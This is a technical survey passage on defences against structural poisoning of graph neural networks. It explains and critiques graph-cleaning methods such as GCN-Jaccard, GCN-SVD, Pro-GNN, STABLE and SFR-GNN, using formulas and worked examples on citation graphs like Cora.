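Attacks leave traces, so a defender can find the links that look like an attacker's work, delete them or give them less weight, and train the classifier on the cleaned graph. Researchers call this structure refinement. It suits poisoning because it needs only the graph that the defender already has, although most of these methods assume that the attacker has not changed the node features.

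In their survey of 49 defences, Mujkanovic and colleagues distinguish methods that refine a graph without labels from those that use them. A method without labels assesses a link by the features of its two nodes or by its place in the graph. It can finish before training starts, and any model can then learn from the cleaned graph. A method with labels also measures whether changing a link lowers a classifier's loss. This shows which links matter for the task, but the classifier has learned from the poisoned graph.

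### GCN-Jaccard

The simplest method relies on attackers' tendency to link nodes with dissimilar features. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) began with one paper in Cora-ML that a GCN classified correctly with high confidence. After Nettack altered the graph, a retrained GCN put the paper in the wrong class with a confidence of 0.998. When they also let training adjust the weight of every link, changing nothing else, the GCN gave the right class with a confidence of 0.912. Most of the links that ended up with low weights joined the paper to others that shared none of its words, and the attack had added all the links with no shared words.

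This was a single hand-picked node, but it suggested a shortcut. If training mostly learns to ignore links between papers with no words in common, a defender can delete those links beforehand and skip the extra weights. The resulting method, GCN-Jaccard, scores each link with the Jaccard similarity of its two nodes,

$$J_{u,v}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ is the number of words that both papers use, $M_{10}$ the number that only $u$ uses and $M_{01}$ the number that only $v$ uses. Take a vocabulary of eight words and two papers:

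$$u=(1,1,0,1,0,0,1,0),\qquad v=(1,0,0,1,1,0,0,0).$$

Both papers use the first and fourth words, so $M_{11}=2$. Only $u$ uses the second and seventh, and only $v$ uses the fifth, so the similarity is $2/(1+2+2)=0.4$. The three words that neither paper uses don't count. In Cora, most of the vocabulary is missing from both papers in any pair, so counting these absences would make almost every pair look alike.

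Wu and colleagues deleted only the links with a similarity of exactly zero. This takes one pass over the existing links and added less than eight seconds to training on Cora-ML. Others set a higher threshold. For example, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, compared their own defence with GCN-Jaccard and chose GCN-Jaccard's threshold from six values between 0.01 and 0.1.

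These thresholds look low, but honest links often have low scores too. Suppose that every paper uses 20 words, so that two papers with $k$ words in common have a similarity of $k/(40-k)$, and that a paper has three honest links and two false ones:

| Link | Shared words | Similarity | Delete if zero | Delete below 0.05 | Delete below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 0.143 | keep | keep | keep |
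| Honest | 1 | 0.026 | keep | delete | delete |
| Honest | 0 | 0 | delete | delete | delete |
| False | 0 | 0 | delete | delete | delete |
| False | 2 | 0.053 | keep | keep | delete |

Only the strictest threshold removes both false links, and it leaves the paper with one of its three genuine neighbours. The numbers are invented but plausible. In one attack that Wu and colleagues examined, Nettack deleted a genuine link because the two papers were so similar, yet their similarity score was only 0.113.

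Deleting the zero-similarity links hardly changed the GCN's accuracy on clean graphs, but Jin and colleagues measured a loss of about 1.5 points on clean Cora when they used a tuned threshold. Any method that deletes links faces this trade-off. *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (2024) examined two later cleaners that score links better than word overlap does. As these cleaners removed more links, most of the remaining links were clean, but they also deleted many clean links, and the loss of structure limited their robustness.

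GCN-Jaccard also considers only the raw features. Two papers that cite the same dozen works get a score of zero if they share no words. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Representations Make A Stronger Defender*, object to raw features in general because they cannot represent a node's position in the graph. Numerical features also need a different similarity measure. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) treats Jaccard similarity as one of five interchangeable scores for ranking links before deletion. Two of the five need a surrogate model trained in advance.

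### GCN-SVD

GCN-SVD uses the graph's spectrum instead of its features. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, discovered the trace that Nettack leaves there and built the defence on it. They work with singular values, which for a symmetric matrix are the eigenvalues without their signs. The defence computes the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the poisoned matrix, which splits it into a sum of simple matrices in order of importance, and keeps the first $r$ of them:

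$$A_r=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the corresponding singular vectors. No other matrix of rank $r$ is closer to $A$ than $A_r$ in total squared difference. A GCN then trains on $A_r$ instead of $A$.

A small graph shows why this can remove a false link. Take two groups of ten papers, where every paper is linked to itself and to each member of its own group. The adjacency matrix has two singular values of 10, one per group, and the rest are zero. An attacker then links a paper in one group to a paper in the other. The singular values become 10.11, 9.91, 0.91 and 0.89. The two large ones still come from the groups, and the two small ones come from the false link. If the defender keeps only the two large ones, the false link's entry in the matrix falls from 1 to 0.19, while the entries for the original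 links stay between 0.99 and 1.03.

The calculation also shows that the defence gives every pair of papers across the two groups a nonzero weight, although the attacker changed only one pair. The two papers at the ends of the false link now have weights of about 0.09 to all the other members of the opposite group, and the remaining pairs across the groups have weights of about −0.01. *GARNET* (2022) criticises low-rank defences in general for turning a sparse graph into a dense matrix, which limits their use on large graphs, and for keeping so little of the spectrum that useful structure may be lost. A genuine citation between two fields looks just like the false link in this example. Entezari and colleagues found the best results at $r=10$, which leaves ten singular values to describe a graph of more than two thousand papers. On clean Cora-ML, this lowered the share of correctly classified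 target papers from 82 to 76 percent.

They also estimated which attacks the method would miss. If an attacker changes $n$ links that all touch one target, the matrix of changes has a largest singular value of $\sqrt{n}$. Nettack's usual budget is the target's degree $d$ plus two. If the changes are to disappear, $\sqrt{d+2}$ must be smaller than the last singular value that the defender keeps, which gives

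$$d<\sigma_r^2-2.$$

If the tenth singular value, $\sigma_{10}$, is 6, for example, the method should remove attacks on nodes with fewer than 34 links. Entezari and colleagues estimated that fewer than 0.4 percent of nodes in the three graphs they used had more than $\sigma_{10}^2$ links.

This estimate is only a rule of thumb, because the changes and the clean graph do not have separate singular values once they are in the same matrix. Truncation keeps false links that line up with the large components of the graph, and an attacker who knows the defence can look for such links. The estimate also assumes a handful of changes around one node, whereas Metattack spreads hundreds over the graph. Jin and colleagues found that GCN-SVD lost accuracy quickly under Metattack. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) attributes this weakness to cleaning the graph separately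 from training, which gives the classifier no influence over which parts of the graph are kept.

### Pro-GNN

Jin and colleagues' own method, Pro-GNN, removes that separation. It treats the clean graph as an unknown matrix $S$, with a weight between 0 and 1 for every pair of nodes, and learns it together with the classifier's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{S,\theta}\ \|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}(\theta,S,X,Y_L)+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat{L}X).$$

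The first term is the sum of squared differences between the learned graph and the poisoned one. It keeps the two close, on the assumption that the attacker had a small budget. The second term adds up all the weights in $S$, so it penalises density. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the labelled nodes $Y_L$. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the terms, and the defender has to tune all four.

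The term $\|S\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. It stands in for the rank because the rank changes only in jumps. In the example with two groups, the clean graph has a nuclear norm of 20. Adding the false link raises it to 21.8, so deleting that link lowers the penalty, whereas deleting a normal link from the clean graph raises it to 21.6. The penalty therefore favours removing the false link and keeping the normal ones, at least in a graph this tidy. Jin and colleagues saw the same tendency in a real graph attacked with Metattack, where removing the false links reduced the rank faster than removing normal ones.

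The last term measures how much the features of linked nodes differ. Written out, it is

$$\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat{L}X)=\frac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ holds the features of node $i$ and $d_i$ is its degree in the learned graph. Apart from the degree correction, each link between two papers costs its weight times the number of words that only one of them uses, or 3 for the papers $u$ and $v$ above. The term relies on the same trace as GCN-Jaccard, but a dissimilar pair now loses weight gradually, and the other terms can outweigh the penalty if the link helps to classify labelled nodes. On Polblogs, which has no features, Jin and colleagues had to drop the term.

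Training starts with $S=A$ and random classifier weights, and then repeats these steps:

1. Move $S$ a small step down the gradient of the distance, label and feature terms.
2. Compute the SVD of $S$, subtract a fixed amount from every singular value and set any that become negative to zero.
3. Shrink every entry of $S$ towards zero by a fixed amount.
4. Make $S$ symmetric again and clip its entries to between 0 and 1.
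5. Train the classifier on the new $S$ for a few steps.

GCN-SVD either keeps a singular value unchanged or drops it, whereas the second step shrinks them all. In the two-group example, subtracting 1 from each value removes the two that come from the false link and reduces the large ones to about 9.1 and 8.9. This step also makes Pro-GNN slow, because the method needs a new SVD at every update of the graph, and a full SVD takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. PubMed has about eight times as many nodes as the version of Cora that Jin and colleagues used, so each decomposition takes about 500 times as long. Pro-GNN also has to store a weight for every pair of nodes.

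Jin and colleagues tested the terms one at a time on Cora and Citeseer. The rank penalty, which takes the most computation, did better alone than any other single term. The label loss alone worked when the attacker had changed few links and got worse as the number grew. This is partly because the loss covers only the labelled nodes, a tenth of the graph in these tests, and with a two-layer GCN it gives no direct signal about links far from any of them. The loss also depends on a classifier trained on the same false links.

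Joint training helps when the poisoning is light. Jin and colleagues tested a two-stage version of their method, which learns the graph without the label loss and then trains a GCN on it. On Cora with 5 percent of the links changed, the two-stage version reached 73.7 percent accuracy, compared with 82.3 percent for joint training and 76.6 percent for a GCN with no defence. The fixed penalties had apparently damaged the genuine links more than the attack had. With 25 percent of the links changed, the two versions were about equal, at 70.6 percent for two-stage and 69.7 percent for joint training.

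### FocusedCleaner

Zhu and colleagues went back to cleaning the graph before training, but still used the labels. Their FocusedCleaner runs Metattack's procedure in reverse, with a linear surrogate. In each round it deletes the link whose removal should lower a loss most, and it stops after $B$ deletions, its cleaning budget.

This method can only delete links. An earlier method, GASOLINE, used a similar search but could also add them. When Zhu and colleagues ran GASOLINE on a version of Cora poisoned by Metattack, it mostly added links and removed none of the false ones. Restricting it to deletions meant it searched only the existing links instead of every pair of nodes, and the GCN's accuracy on the resulting graph rose from 62.3 to 74.1 percent.

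The choice of loss deals with some of the trouble that labels cause. At step $t$, FocusedCleaner minimises

$$\Big(1-\frac{t}{B}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}+\frac{t}{B}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}+\eta\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat{L}X).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on validation nodes, whose true labels the defender has but does not use to train the surrogate. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}$ is the loss on the test nodes, measured against the surrogate's own predictions. Those predictions are badly skewed at the start, so they have no weight in the first step and gain weight only as the graph gets cleaner. The last term is Pro-GNN's feature penalty.

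The "focus" in FocusedCleaner's name refers to its second component, which tries to identify the nodes the attack has touched. One version compares each node's predicted class probabilities and compressed features with those of its neighbours, fits a statistical model to the differences and flags the outliers. Another trains a small network to predict links and flags nodes that have an implausible link. FocusedCleaner then deletes only links that touch a flagged node, and it leaves flagged nodes out of the loss. By default, the first version initially flags about 40 percent of nodes, so it narrows the search but doesn't show exactly which nodes were attacked.

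The defender must also decide how many links to delete, usually without knowing how many the attacker added. Zhu and colleagues set this budget at 10 percent of the links. They measured success by the Jaccard similarity between the deleted links and the false ones, which is the number of links in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity was highest when the budget matched the size of the attack. When the attack changed 5 percent of the links, the similarity was 36 percent. On a graph of Cora's size, this would mean deleting about 210 of the 253 false links along with some 320 original ones. Even a perfect detector would have to delete about 280 original links to use up the budget.

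The poisoning also affects the detector, which uses the output of a model trained on the poisoned graph. *Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense Against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that false links make the nodes they connect look more alike, so representations learned from an attacked graph are often a poor guide to which links are false. Suppose a paper and its two neighbours all have the value 1, and another paper and its two neighbours all have −1. Averaging each paper's value with those of its neighbours gives 1 and −1. If an attacker links the two papers, their averages become 0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference a detector could use. FocusedCleaner has some protection because it also compares the nodes' original features, which a false link cannot change. On Polblogs, which has no node features, it sometimes found fewer false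 links than the deletion-only version of GASOLINE, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that the missing features were the reason.

A more recent method, *Grimm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), looks for signs of poisoning during training. It records how each node's features in one layer change from epoch to epoch. On a copy of Cora poisoned by Metattack, these paths looked different for misclassified nodes than for correctly classified ones. Grimm generates many possible paths, discards those that resemble paths from a part of the graph it treats as reliable, and uses the rest as examples of abnormal paths. If a node and one of its links both follow abnormal paths, Grimm deletes the link. If only the node does, Grimm searches for a link that the attacker may have removed. After each repair, it also returns the classifier's weights to an earlier epoch, because the poisoned graph has already affected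 them.

Liu and colleagues call Grimm the first plug-and-play defence against poisoning, meaning that it runs beside an existing model without replacing it. GCN-Jaccard has much the same advantage, since any model can train on its cleaned graph. Liu and colleagues also prove that some function can always separate the paths of attacked nodes from those of other nodes, but the proof does not show that Grimm's detectors come close to that function. The bound Grimm uses to determine which paths are possible applies only to the GCN, and they set it by hand for the other two models they protected.

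## Cleaning the graph with representations learned without labels

A cleaner that compares raw features ignores a node's position in the graph, and a cleaner that uses labels relies on a classifier trained on the poisoned links. Li and colleagues built their defence, STABLE, to avoid both problems. Its encoder, a small graph neural network trained without labels, computes a vector for each node from the node's features and links. STABLE then keeps or deletes each link according to how similar its two nodes' vectors are.

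Metattack chooses which links to change so as to raise a classifier's loss, and this degrades the vectors inside a similar classifier along with its accuracy. Li and colleagues expected an encoder trained for a different goal to suffer less, because the attack does not target that goal. They used GRCN, which weights links by comparing a classifier's own vectors, to illustrate the problem. On clean Cora, GRCN scored four points above GCN-Jaccard, but after Metattack changed 20 percent of the links, it scored eight points below.

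Learning without labels is not enough to protect an encoder from poisoning. DeepWalk also learns its vectors without labels, and Nettack's changes misled it almost as badly as a GCN. An attacker can also target a label-free training goal directly, as the attacks on node embeddings do. The encoder therefore needs a cleaner graph to learn from, whatever its goal. When Li and colleagues tested five reduced versions of STABLE, the one that skipped the preliminary cleaning did worst.

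### How STABLE works

STABLE begins with the same kind of rough pruning as GCN-Jaccard. It deletes every link whose Jaccard similarity is below a threshold $t_1$, which Li and colleagues set at 0.03 for Cora. Let $A^P$ be the pruned adjacency matrix, and let $E$ be a matrix that marks the deleted links. STABLE then makes slightly different copies of the pruned graph, called views, by restoring some of the deleted links at random:

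$$A^P_j=A^P+E\circ P_j.$$

Here $P_j$ is a random matrix of zeros and ones that restores about a fifth of the deleted links. With 20 percent of Cora's links changed, the rough pruning deleted 1,705 links, 691 of them false. Each view would then restore about 340 of the deleted links, including about 140 false ones, so each view resembles the pruned graph after a weak attack. Li and colleagues use two views.

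The encoder is a one-layer GCN with a contrastive goal, meaning that it learns by telling real examples from fake ones. The real examples are the vectors $h_i$ that it computes for the nodes of the pruned graph. To make the fakes, STABLE shuffles the features, so that each paper gets another paper's words but keeps its own links, and computes the vectors $\tilde h_i$. It also averages all the vectors of view $j$ into one summary vector $s_j$. A discriminator $D$, a scoring function that trains along with the encoder, estimates the probability that a vector and a summary belong together. For $N$ nodes and $M$ views the loss is

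$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\log D(h_i,s_j)+\log\big(1-D(\tilde h_i,s_j)\big)\Big].$$

If the discriminator can't separate real vectors from fakes, it gives every pair a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it gives the real vectors 0.9 and the fakes 0.1, the loss falls to 0.11. Shuffling keeps the links but breaks the match between a paper's words and its neighbours' words, so to lower the loss the encoder has to produce vectors that reflect this match.

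Li and colleagues also expect the views to make the encoder insensitive to suspect links, because the vectors come from a graph without those links and the summaries from graphs with some of them. The views encourage this only indirectly, since each summary averages 2,485 papers and a few hundred extra links hardly change it. They still seem to help, as accuracy fell when Li and colleagues left them out. Views with random additions and deletions did about as badly as no views.

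After training the encoder, STABLE returns to the attacked graph and reconsiders every link:

$$A^R_{ij}=1\ \text{ if }\ A_{ij}=1\ \text{ and }\ \cos(h_i,h_j)>t_2,\quad\text{otherwise } 0.$$

A link that the rough pruning deleted can therefore come back if the learned vectors agree. On Cora the best threshold $t_2$ was 0.2. STABLE then adds links from each node to the $k$ nodes with the most similar vectors. If $T^k$ is the matrix of these additions, the final graph is

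$$A^*=A^R+T^k.$$

On Cora, the best $k$ was 1 for the clean graph, 7 for attacks that changed between 10 and 35 percent of the links, and 13 at 50 percent. With $k=7$, STABLE adds about 17,400 entries to the matrix, whereas the links that survive a 20 percent attack and the second pruning fill only about 10,000. More than half of the entries the classifier averages over therefore come from neighbours that STABLE chose. Li and colleagues also tried a threshold so low that the second pruning deleted nothing, and accuracy stayed competitive. STABLE thus seems to work partly by diluting false links, not only by finding them.

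The last step changes the GCN that classifies the nodes. It takes the learned vectors as input instead of the raw words, and it weights neighbours differently:

$$h_i^{(l+1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigg(\Big(\sum_{j}\frac{(d_id_j)^{\alpha}}{Z}\,h_j^{(l)}+\beta\,h_i^{(l)}\Big)W^{(l)}\bigg).$$

The sum runs over the neighbours of node $i$, excluding $i$ itself, $d$ is the degree, $Z$ is a normalising constant and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With $\alpha=-0.5$ the neighbours' weights follow the GCN rule, which gives more weight to neighbours with few links. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of Metattack's false links on Cora joined two nodes whose degrees added up to less than 5, so they made $\alpha$ positive. If a paper has one neighbour of degree 3 and one of degree 30, the GCN rule gives the first about three times the weight of the second, while $\alpha=0.6$ gives the second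 about four times the weight of the first. Setting $\beta=2$ also gives more weight to the paper's own vector.

With this change alone, and no cleaning, the GCN gained nine points under a 20 percent attack and lost less than one point on the clean graph. The change suits cases where the attacker does not know about it. An attacker who does could add false links from well-connected nodes, which would then get the largest weights.

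### Precision and recall of the pruning

A cleaner's precision is the share of the links it deleted that were false, and its recall is the share of all false links that it deleted. Li and colleagues report precision, and the graph's size allows a rough estimate of recall. Their version of Cora has 5,069 links, so a 20 percent attack makes 1,013 changes. If all of these were insertions, recall would be the number of false links deleted divided by 1,013.

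The STABLE paper compares its method with GCN-Jaccard and with GNNGuard, a defence that, like GCN-Jaccard, scores links by raw features, but does so during training. For a fair comparison, each method was tuned to delete about the same number of links. The paper does not state the size of this attack, but it was most likely 20 percent, since STABLE found 601 false links, more than a 10 percent attack would have added.

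| Cleaner | Links deleted | False | Genuine | Precision (%) | Recall (%), at least | False links left, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | 1,008 | 447 | 561 | 44 | 44 | 566 |
| GNNGuard | 1,082 | 482 | 600 | 45 | 48 | 531 |
| STABLE, rough pruning | 1,705 | 691 | 1,014 | 41 | 68 | 322 |
| STABLE, second pruning | 1,035 | 601 | 434 | 58 | 59 | 412 |

The recall figure is a lower bound because Metattack also deletes some links. Deletions made up about a tenth of the changes in the 5 percent attack on the same graph. At that rate, STABLE's second pruning would leave roughly 300 false links, still more than a 5 percent attack adds.

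The learned vectors are better evidence of which links are false than shared words are. Deleting about 1,000 links at random would have a precision of about 17 percent, compared with 44 percent for GCN-Jaccard and 58 percent for STABLE. STABLE's second pruning starts again from the attacked graph, so its deletions are not added to those of the first, rough pruning. It deletes 90 fewer false links than the rough pruning, but also 580 fewer genuine ones. Making the word-overlap threshold stricter works less well. The rough pruning uses the same score as GCN-Jaccard and deletes 697 more links, but only 244 of the extra links are false.

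Deleting a genuine link is not always a loss. Of the 1,014 genuine links that the rough pruning deleted, 259 joined papers on different topics. Li and colleagues count these as helpful deletions, along with the deleted adversarial links, which makes 950 of the 1,705 deletions helpful, or 56 percent. That share is probably too high, since Ma and colleagues showed that some links between classes do no harm.

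### Training on a trusted part of the graph

*Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* argues that STABLE deletes too many genuine links and does nothing to make up for losing them. Its method, SG-GSR, first selects links even more strictly, but uses the selected links only for training and later returns to the full graph.

SG-GSR scores each link by the cosine similarity of its two nodes' features and by the similarity of their node2vec embeddings, which come from random walks on the graph, much as DeepWalk's do. A link enters the trusted subgraph only if it ranks high on both scores. The embedding score guards against unreliable features, whereas STABLE's rough pruning uses features alone. In SG-GSR's experiments, adding random noise to Cora's features reduced the share of genuine links from 96 to 88 percent among the half of links whose nodes had the most similar features.

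The trusted subgraph contains few false links but omits many genuine ones. After Metattack had changed 25 percent of Cora's links, the trusted 40 percent of the attacked graph's links were about 95 percent genuine. If nearly all the changes were insertions, the attacked graph had about 6,300 links and the subgraph about 2,500. Cleaning would then have removed about 90 percent of the false links, leaving roughly 130 of 1,270, but it would also have removed more than half of the 5,069 genuine links.

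SG-GSR makes up for the loss by adding links that the subgraph lacks. It lists each node's nearest neighbours by features and by node2vec embeddings. From these candidates, it picks the pairs whose predicted class probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ are closest, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}_{ij}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\|m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_j\|m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p_i+p_j).$$

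It then trains a graph attention network to classify the labelled nodes as usual and, at the same time, to give high scores to links in the enlarged subgraph and low scores to random pairs of unlinked nodes. If the network trained on the whole attacked graph instead, the false links would count as examples of good ones.

Low-degree nodes pose a further difficulty. They have few links in the original graph and even fewer in the subgraph, so the scoring task would mostly reflect well-connected nodes. SG-GSR therefore divides the links into three groups, according to whether they join two low-degree nodes, two high-degree nodes, or one of each. It averages the loss within each group and adds the three averages. Links between two low-degree nodes then get a third of the weight even if they make up only a tenth of the links.

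Finally, the trained network runs on the full attacked graph. It deletes nothing, but most false links get weights close to zero.

Most of STABLE's gain in the ablation results came from keeping false links out of the training. On Cora with 25 percent of the links changed, the plain attention network scored 62.6 percent. Training on the trusted subgraph raised this to 80.6, adding links raised it to 82.1, and grouping by degree raised it to 83.4. The loss of genuine links, which is the objection to STABLE, evidently mattered, but replacing them added only 1.5 of the 21 points gained.

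In another test, a GCN trained on the attacked graph classified only 43.2 percent of nodes correctly when run on the clean graph. A GCN trained on the trusted subgraph reached 81.5 percent, close to the 83.8 percent of one trained on the clean graph. This fits Zügner and Günnemann's finding that Metattack does much of its damage through the weights the model learns.

SG-GSR selects trusted links without using labels, but it does use them for its classification task and to predict the classes that guide which links it adds.

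### False links that disguise themselves

False links make the nodes they join look more alike, even to an encoder trained without labels, if it learns on the attacked graph. *Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense Against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* measured this effect on a copy of Cora attacked with PGD, using an encoder with the same kind of contrastive objective as STABLE's but no preliminary cleaning. The similarity scores computed from the encoder's vectors had nearly the same distribution for false links as for genuine ones.

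The proposed remedy is an anomaly detector that compares a node with its surroundings without mixing the two. For node $i$, it samples a small subgraph by random walks that start at $i$, runs a GCN on the subgraph and averages the result into a vector $h^g_i$. It computes the node's own vector $h_i$ from the node's features alone, with no links involved. A trained scoring function then estimates how well they match:

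$$s_i^+=\sigma\big(h_i^{g}\,W\,h_i\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the score into the range from 0 to 1. The detector computes a second score $s_i^-$ in the same way for the subgraph of another, randomly chosen node, and the anomaly score is $s_i=s_i^--s_i^+$. For example, a paper with $s_i^+=0.9$ for its own surroundings and $s_i^-=0.2$ for random ones has an anomaly score of −0.7. If false links lower $s_i^+$ to 0.5, the anomaly score rises to −0.3. The method adds the anomaly scores of each link's two nodes and deletes the links with the highest sums.

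The detector also makes mistakes. A random walk can cross a false link, and a genuine link of an attacked paper gets a high score along with the false one. On Cora, most genuine links had low scores and were easy to trust, but the scores of some overlapped with those of false links.

The method therefore treats the result as a rough graph $G$ and tries to return genuine links to it. An encoder $f$ first learns on $G$. The method then adds a random batch of deleted links to form a candidate graph $G'$ and computes what it calls the graph pollution degree,

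$$\mathrm{GPD}=I\big(G,f(G)\big)-I\big(G',f(G')\big).$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Here it measures how well the encoder's vectors still describe the graph. An encoder that has fitted a clean graph should describe a polluted one less well. If the difference is below 0.0005, the batch stays in and the encoder continues training on the larger graph. Otherwise the batch is removed.

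STABLE also restores deleted links, but only temporarily, as noise during training, whereas this method restores them permanently. The method accepts or rejects each batch of links as a whole, so it can accept a few false links along with many genuine ones. Against PGD with 20 percent of Cora's links changed, it scored 67.0 percent and STABLE scored 61.9 percent. This method still assumes homophily, as its designers acknowledge, and may do worse on graphs where linked nodes often differ in class.

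### Purifiers that learn what an attack looks like

None of these cleaners trains on links known to be false. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, Lee and Park (2025) create such examples by damaging a clean graph, then train a model, GPR-GAE, to undo the damage. For every 1,000 links in the training graph, they add 1,500 random ones, hide a fifth of all the links and give the rest random weights that differ by up to a factor of three. They train the model to score the original links near 1 and the added ones near 0. The model uses no labels, and any classifier can use the graph it returns.

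To keep false links from disguising themselves, the model uses eight filters of different reach instead of one average over neighbours. Filter $k$ computes

$$H_k=\sum_{m=0}^{k}\gamma_{k,m}\,\hat A^{m}H^{(0)},$$

where $H^{(0)}$ holds transformed node features, $\hat A$ is the degree-normalised adjacency matrix without self-links and the numbers $\gamma_{k,m}$ are trainable. These numbers can be negative, so a filter can subtract neighbours as well as add them.

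In the earlier example, two papers have the values 1 and −1, each has two neighbours that share its value, and a false link between the two papers halves the difference between their averages. It helps to use a filter that instead subtracts the average of a paper's neighbours from the paper's own value. This filter gives 0 for every paper before the attack. After the attack, it gives 0.67 and −0.67 for the two papers joined by the false link and still 0 for all the others.

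GPR-GAE cleans in several passes. If $f$ is the trained model, each pass moves the link weights towards the model's scores:

$$A^{(t+1)}=A^{(t)}+\alpha\big(f(A^{(t)},X)-A^{(t)}\big),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1.$$

Lee and Park take full steps ($\alpha=1$) and stop after at most five passes. They prove that the passes converge if the model is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different graphs closer together. To check this condition, they ran the model on 100 pairs of randomly altered graphs for each dataset and measured the fraction of the distance within each pair that remained. The largest fraction was between 0.28 and 0.46, depending on the dataset. This supports the assumption for random changes, but an attacker does not choose links at random. Convergence also does not guarantee that the final graph is the clean one.

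GPR-GAE needs a clean graph to train on, which is the larger obstacle to using it against poisoning. Lee and Park designed it to defend against evasion attacks. If the training graph is already poisoned, the model learns to score the attacker's links as original.

Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, tested GPR-GAE and other defences on poisoned graphs. On Cora, GPR-GAE's accuracy fell only from 66.1 percent on the clean graph to 65.2 percent after Metattack had changed half as many links as the graph contains. But every other defence scored at least 11 points higher on the clean graph. One explanation is that, after cleaning, the graph no longer gave the classifier much useful structure. On PubMed, GPR-GAE did well, scoring 84.9 percent on the clean graph and 81.3 percent under the same attack.

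Xue and colleagues' method, ProGAP, uses PGD to attack a large clean graph from another field and trains a detector to recognise the inserted links, so it doesn't need a clean copy of the defender's own graph. The detector combines two scores for each link. One comes from GCN vectors together with the raw features of both nodes, and the other is the cosine similarity of the features. For a new graph, the detector stays fixed and only a few parameters adapt, including two vectors, known as prompts, which ProGAP adds to the features of nodes that seem easy to attack. One prompt goes to nodes in sparsely linked surroundings and the other to nodes that are unlike their neighbours. This stage needs labels, because the prompts train on the classification loss of the new graph.

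The transfer worked between quite different graphs. With 25 percent of Cora's links changed, accuracy was 77.7 percent using a detector trained on an Amazon graph of computer products and 74.7 percent using one trained on a graph of photo products. Removing the detector's GCN-based score lowered accuracy on Cora by 15 points, and removing its feature similarity lowered it by 12, while removing either prompt lowered it by only two or three.

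Clean source graphs are easier to find in some fields than in others. *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* calls it unrealistic to rely on clean graphs from a similar domain. ProGAP can use a source graph from a different domain, as it did with product graphs for citation data, but that graph must still be reasonably free of false links.

*Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) also deletes suspect links, but without training a detector. Accuracy on the cleaned graphs often matched or exceeded accuracy on the original clean graph. The paper suggests that this is because real graphs contain noisy or redundant links whose removal helps even without an attacker. If so, precision understates the value of a cleaner, because some of the genuine links it deletes were lowering accuracy.

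### Leaving the links in place

Ai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFR-GNN* that a defender does not have to find the false links. An attacker chooses the links that do the most harm in combination with the nodes' actual features. Ai and colleagues call this the paired effect and expect the same links to do less harm with other features, so the defence only has to break the pairing.

Their argument uses mutual information. For features $X$, links $A$ and labels $Y$, the chain rule gives

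$$I(X,A;Y)=I(X;Y)+I(A;Y\,|\,X).$$

The first term measures what the features $X$ reveal about the labels, which an attacker who changes only links cannot affect. The second measures what the links add once the features are known, and the attack lowers it. Ai and colleagues therefore replace $X$ in the second term with vectors $Z$ that a model has learned from the features. They state that the altered links are less harmful given $Z$ than given $X$.

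SFR-GNN trains in two stages. It first trains a GCN with the identity matrix in place of the adjacency matrix. Each node then has only itself as a neighbour, so the model is in effect an MLP and the attack cannot affect it. The second stage continues training from these weights on the attacked graph, with an extra contrastive loss. For this loss, SFR-GNN makes a second version of the training nodes, replacing each node's features with the average features of randomly chosen training nodes from other classes, as many as the node has links. The loss pulls the model's output for the real features towards its output for these mismatched ones, so that the model relies less on the combination of features and links that the attacker exploited.

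The information argument does not explain why this works. $Z$ is computed from $X$, so $Z$ and the altered links together cannot contain more information about the labels than $X$ and the same links. The claim about pairing is also not true in general. If $Z$ were $X$ with every number doubled, it would carry exactly the same information, and the attack would be just as harmful.

SFR-GNN's initial weights may be a better explanation. No false link has influenced them, and in Zügner and Günnemann's tests, models with such weights lost little accuracy on a poisoned graph. The second stage may not change the weights enough to undo this advantage. Training on the attacked graph is still necessary. When Ai and colleagues left out the second stage, which reduces the method to an MLP, it did worse than any other version.

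Each round of training is much faster with SFR-GNN than with STABLE, taking 1.1 milliseconds rather than 7.3 on Cora and 3.6 rather than 64.1 on PubMed. STABLE also has five extra settings to choose, including $k$, $\alpha$ and the two pruning thresholds. Ai and colleagues count none for SFR-GNN, although the defender still has to decide how long each stage lasts.

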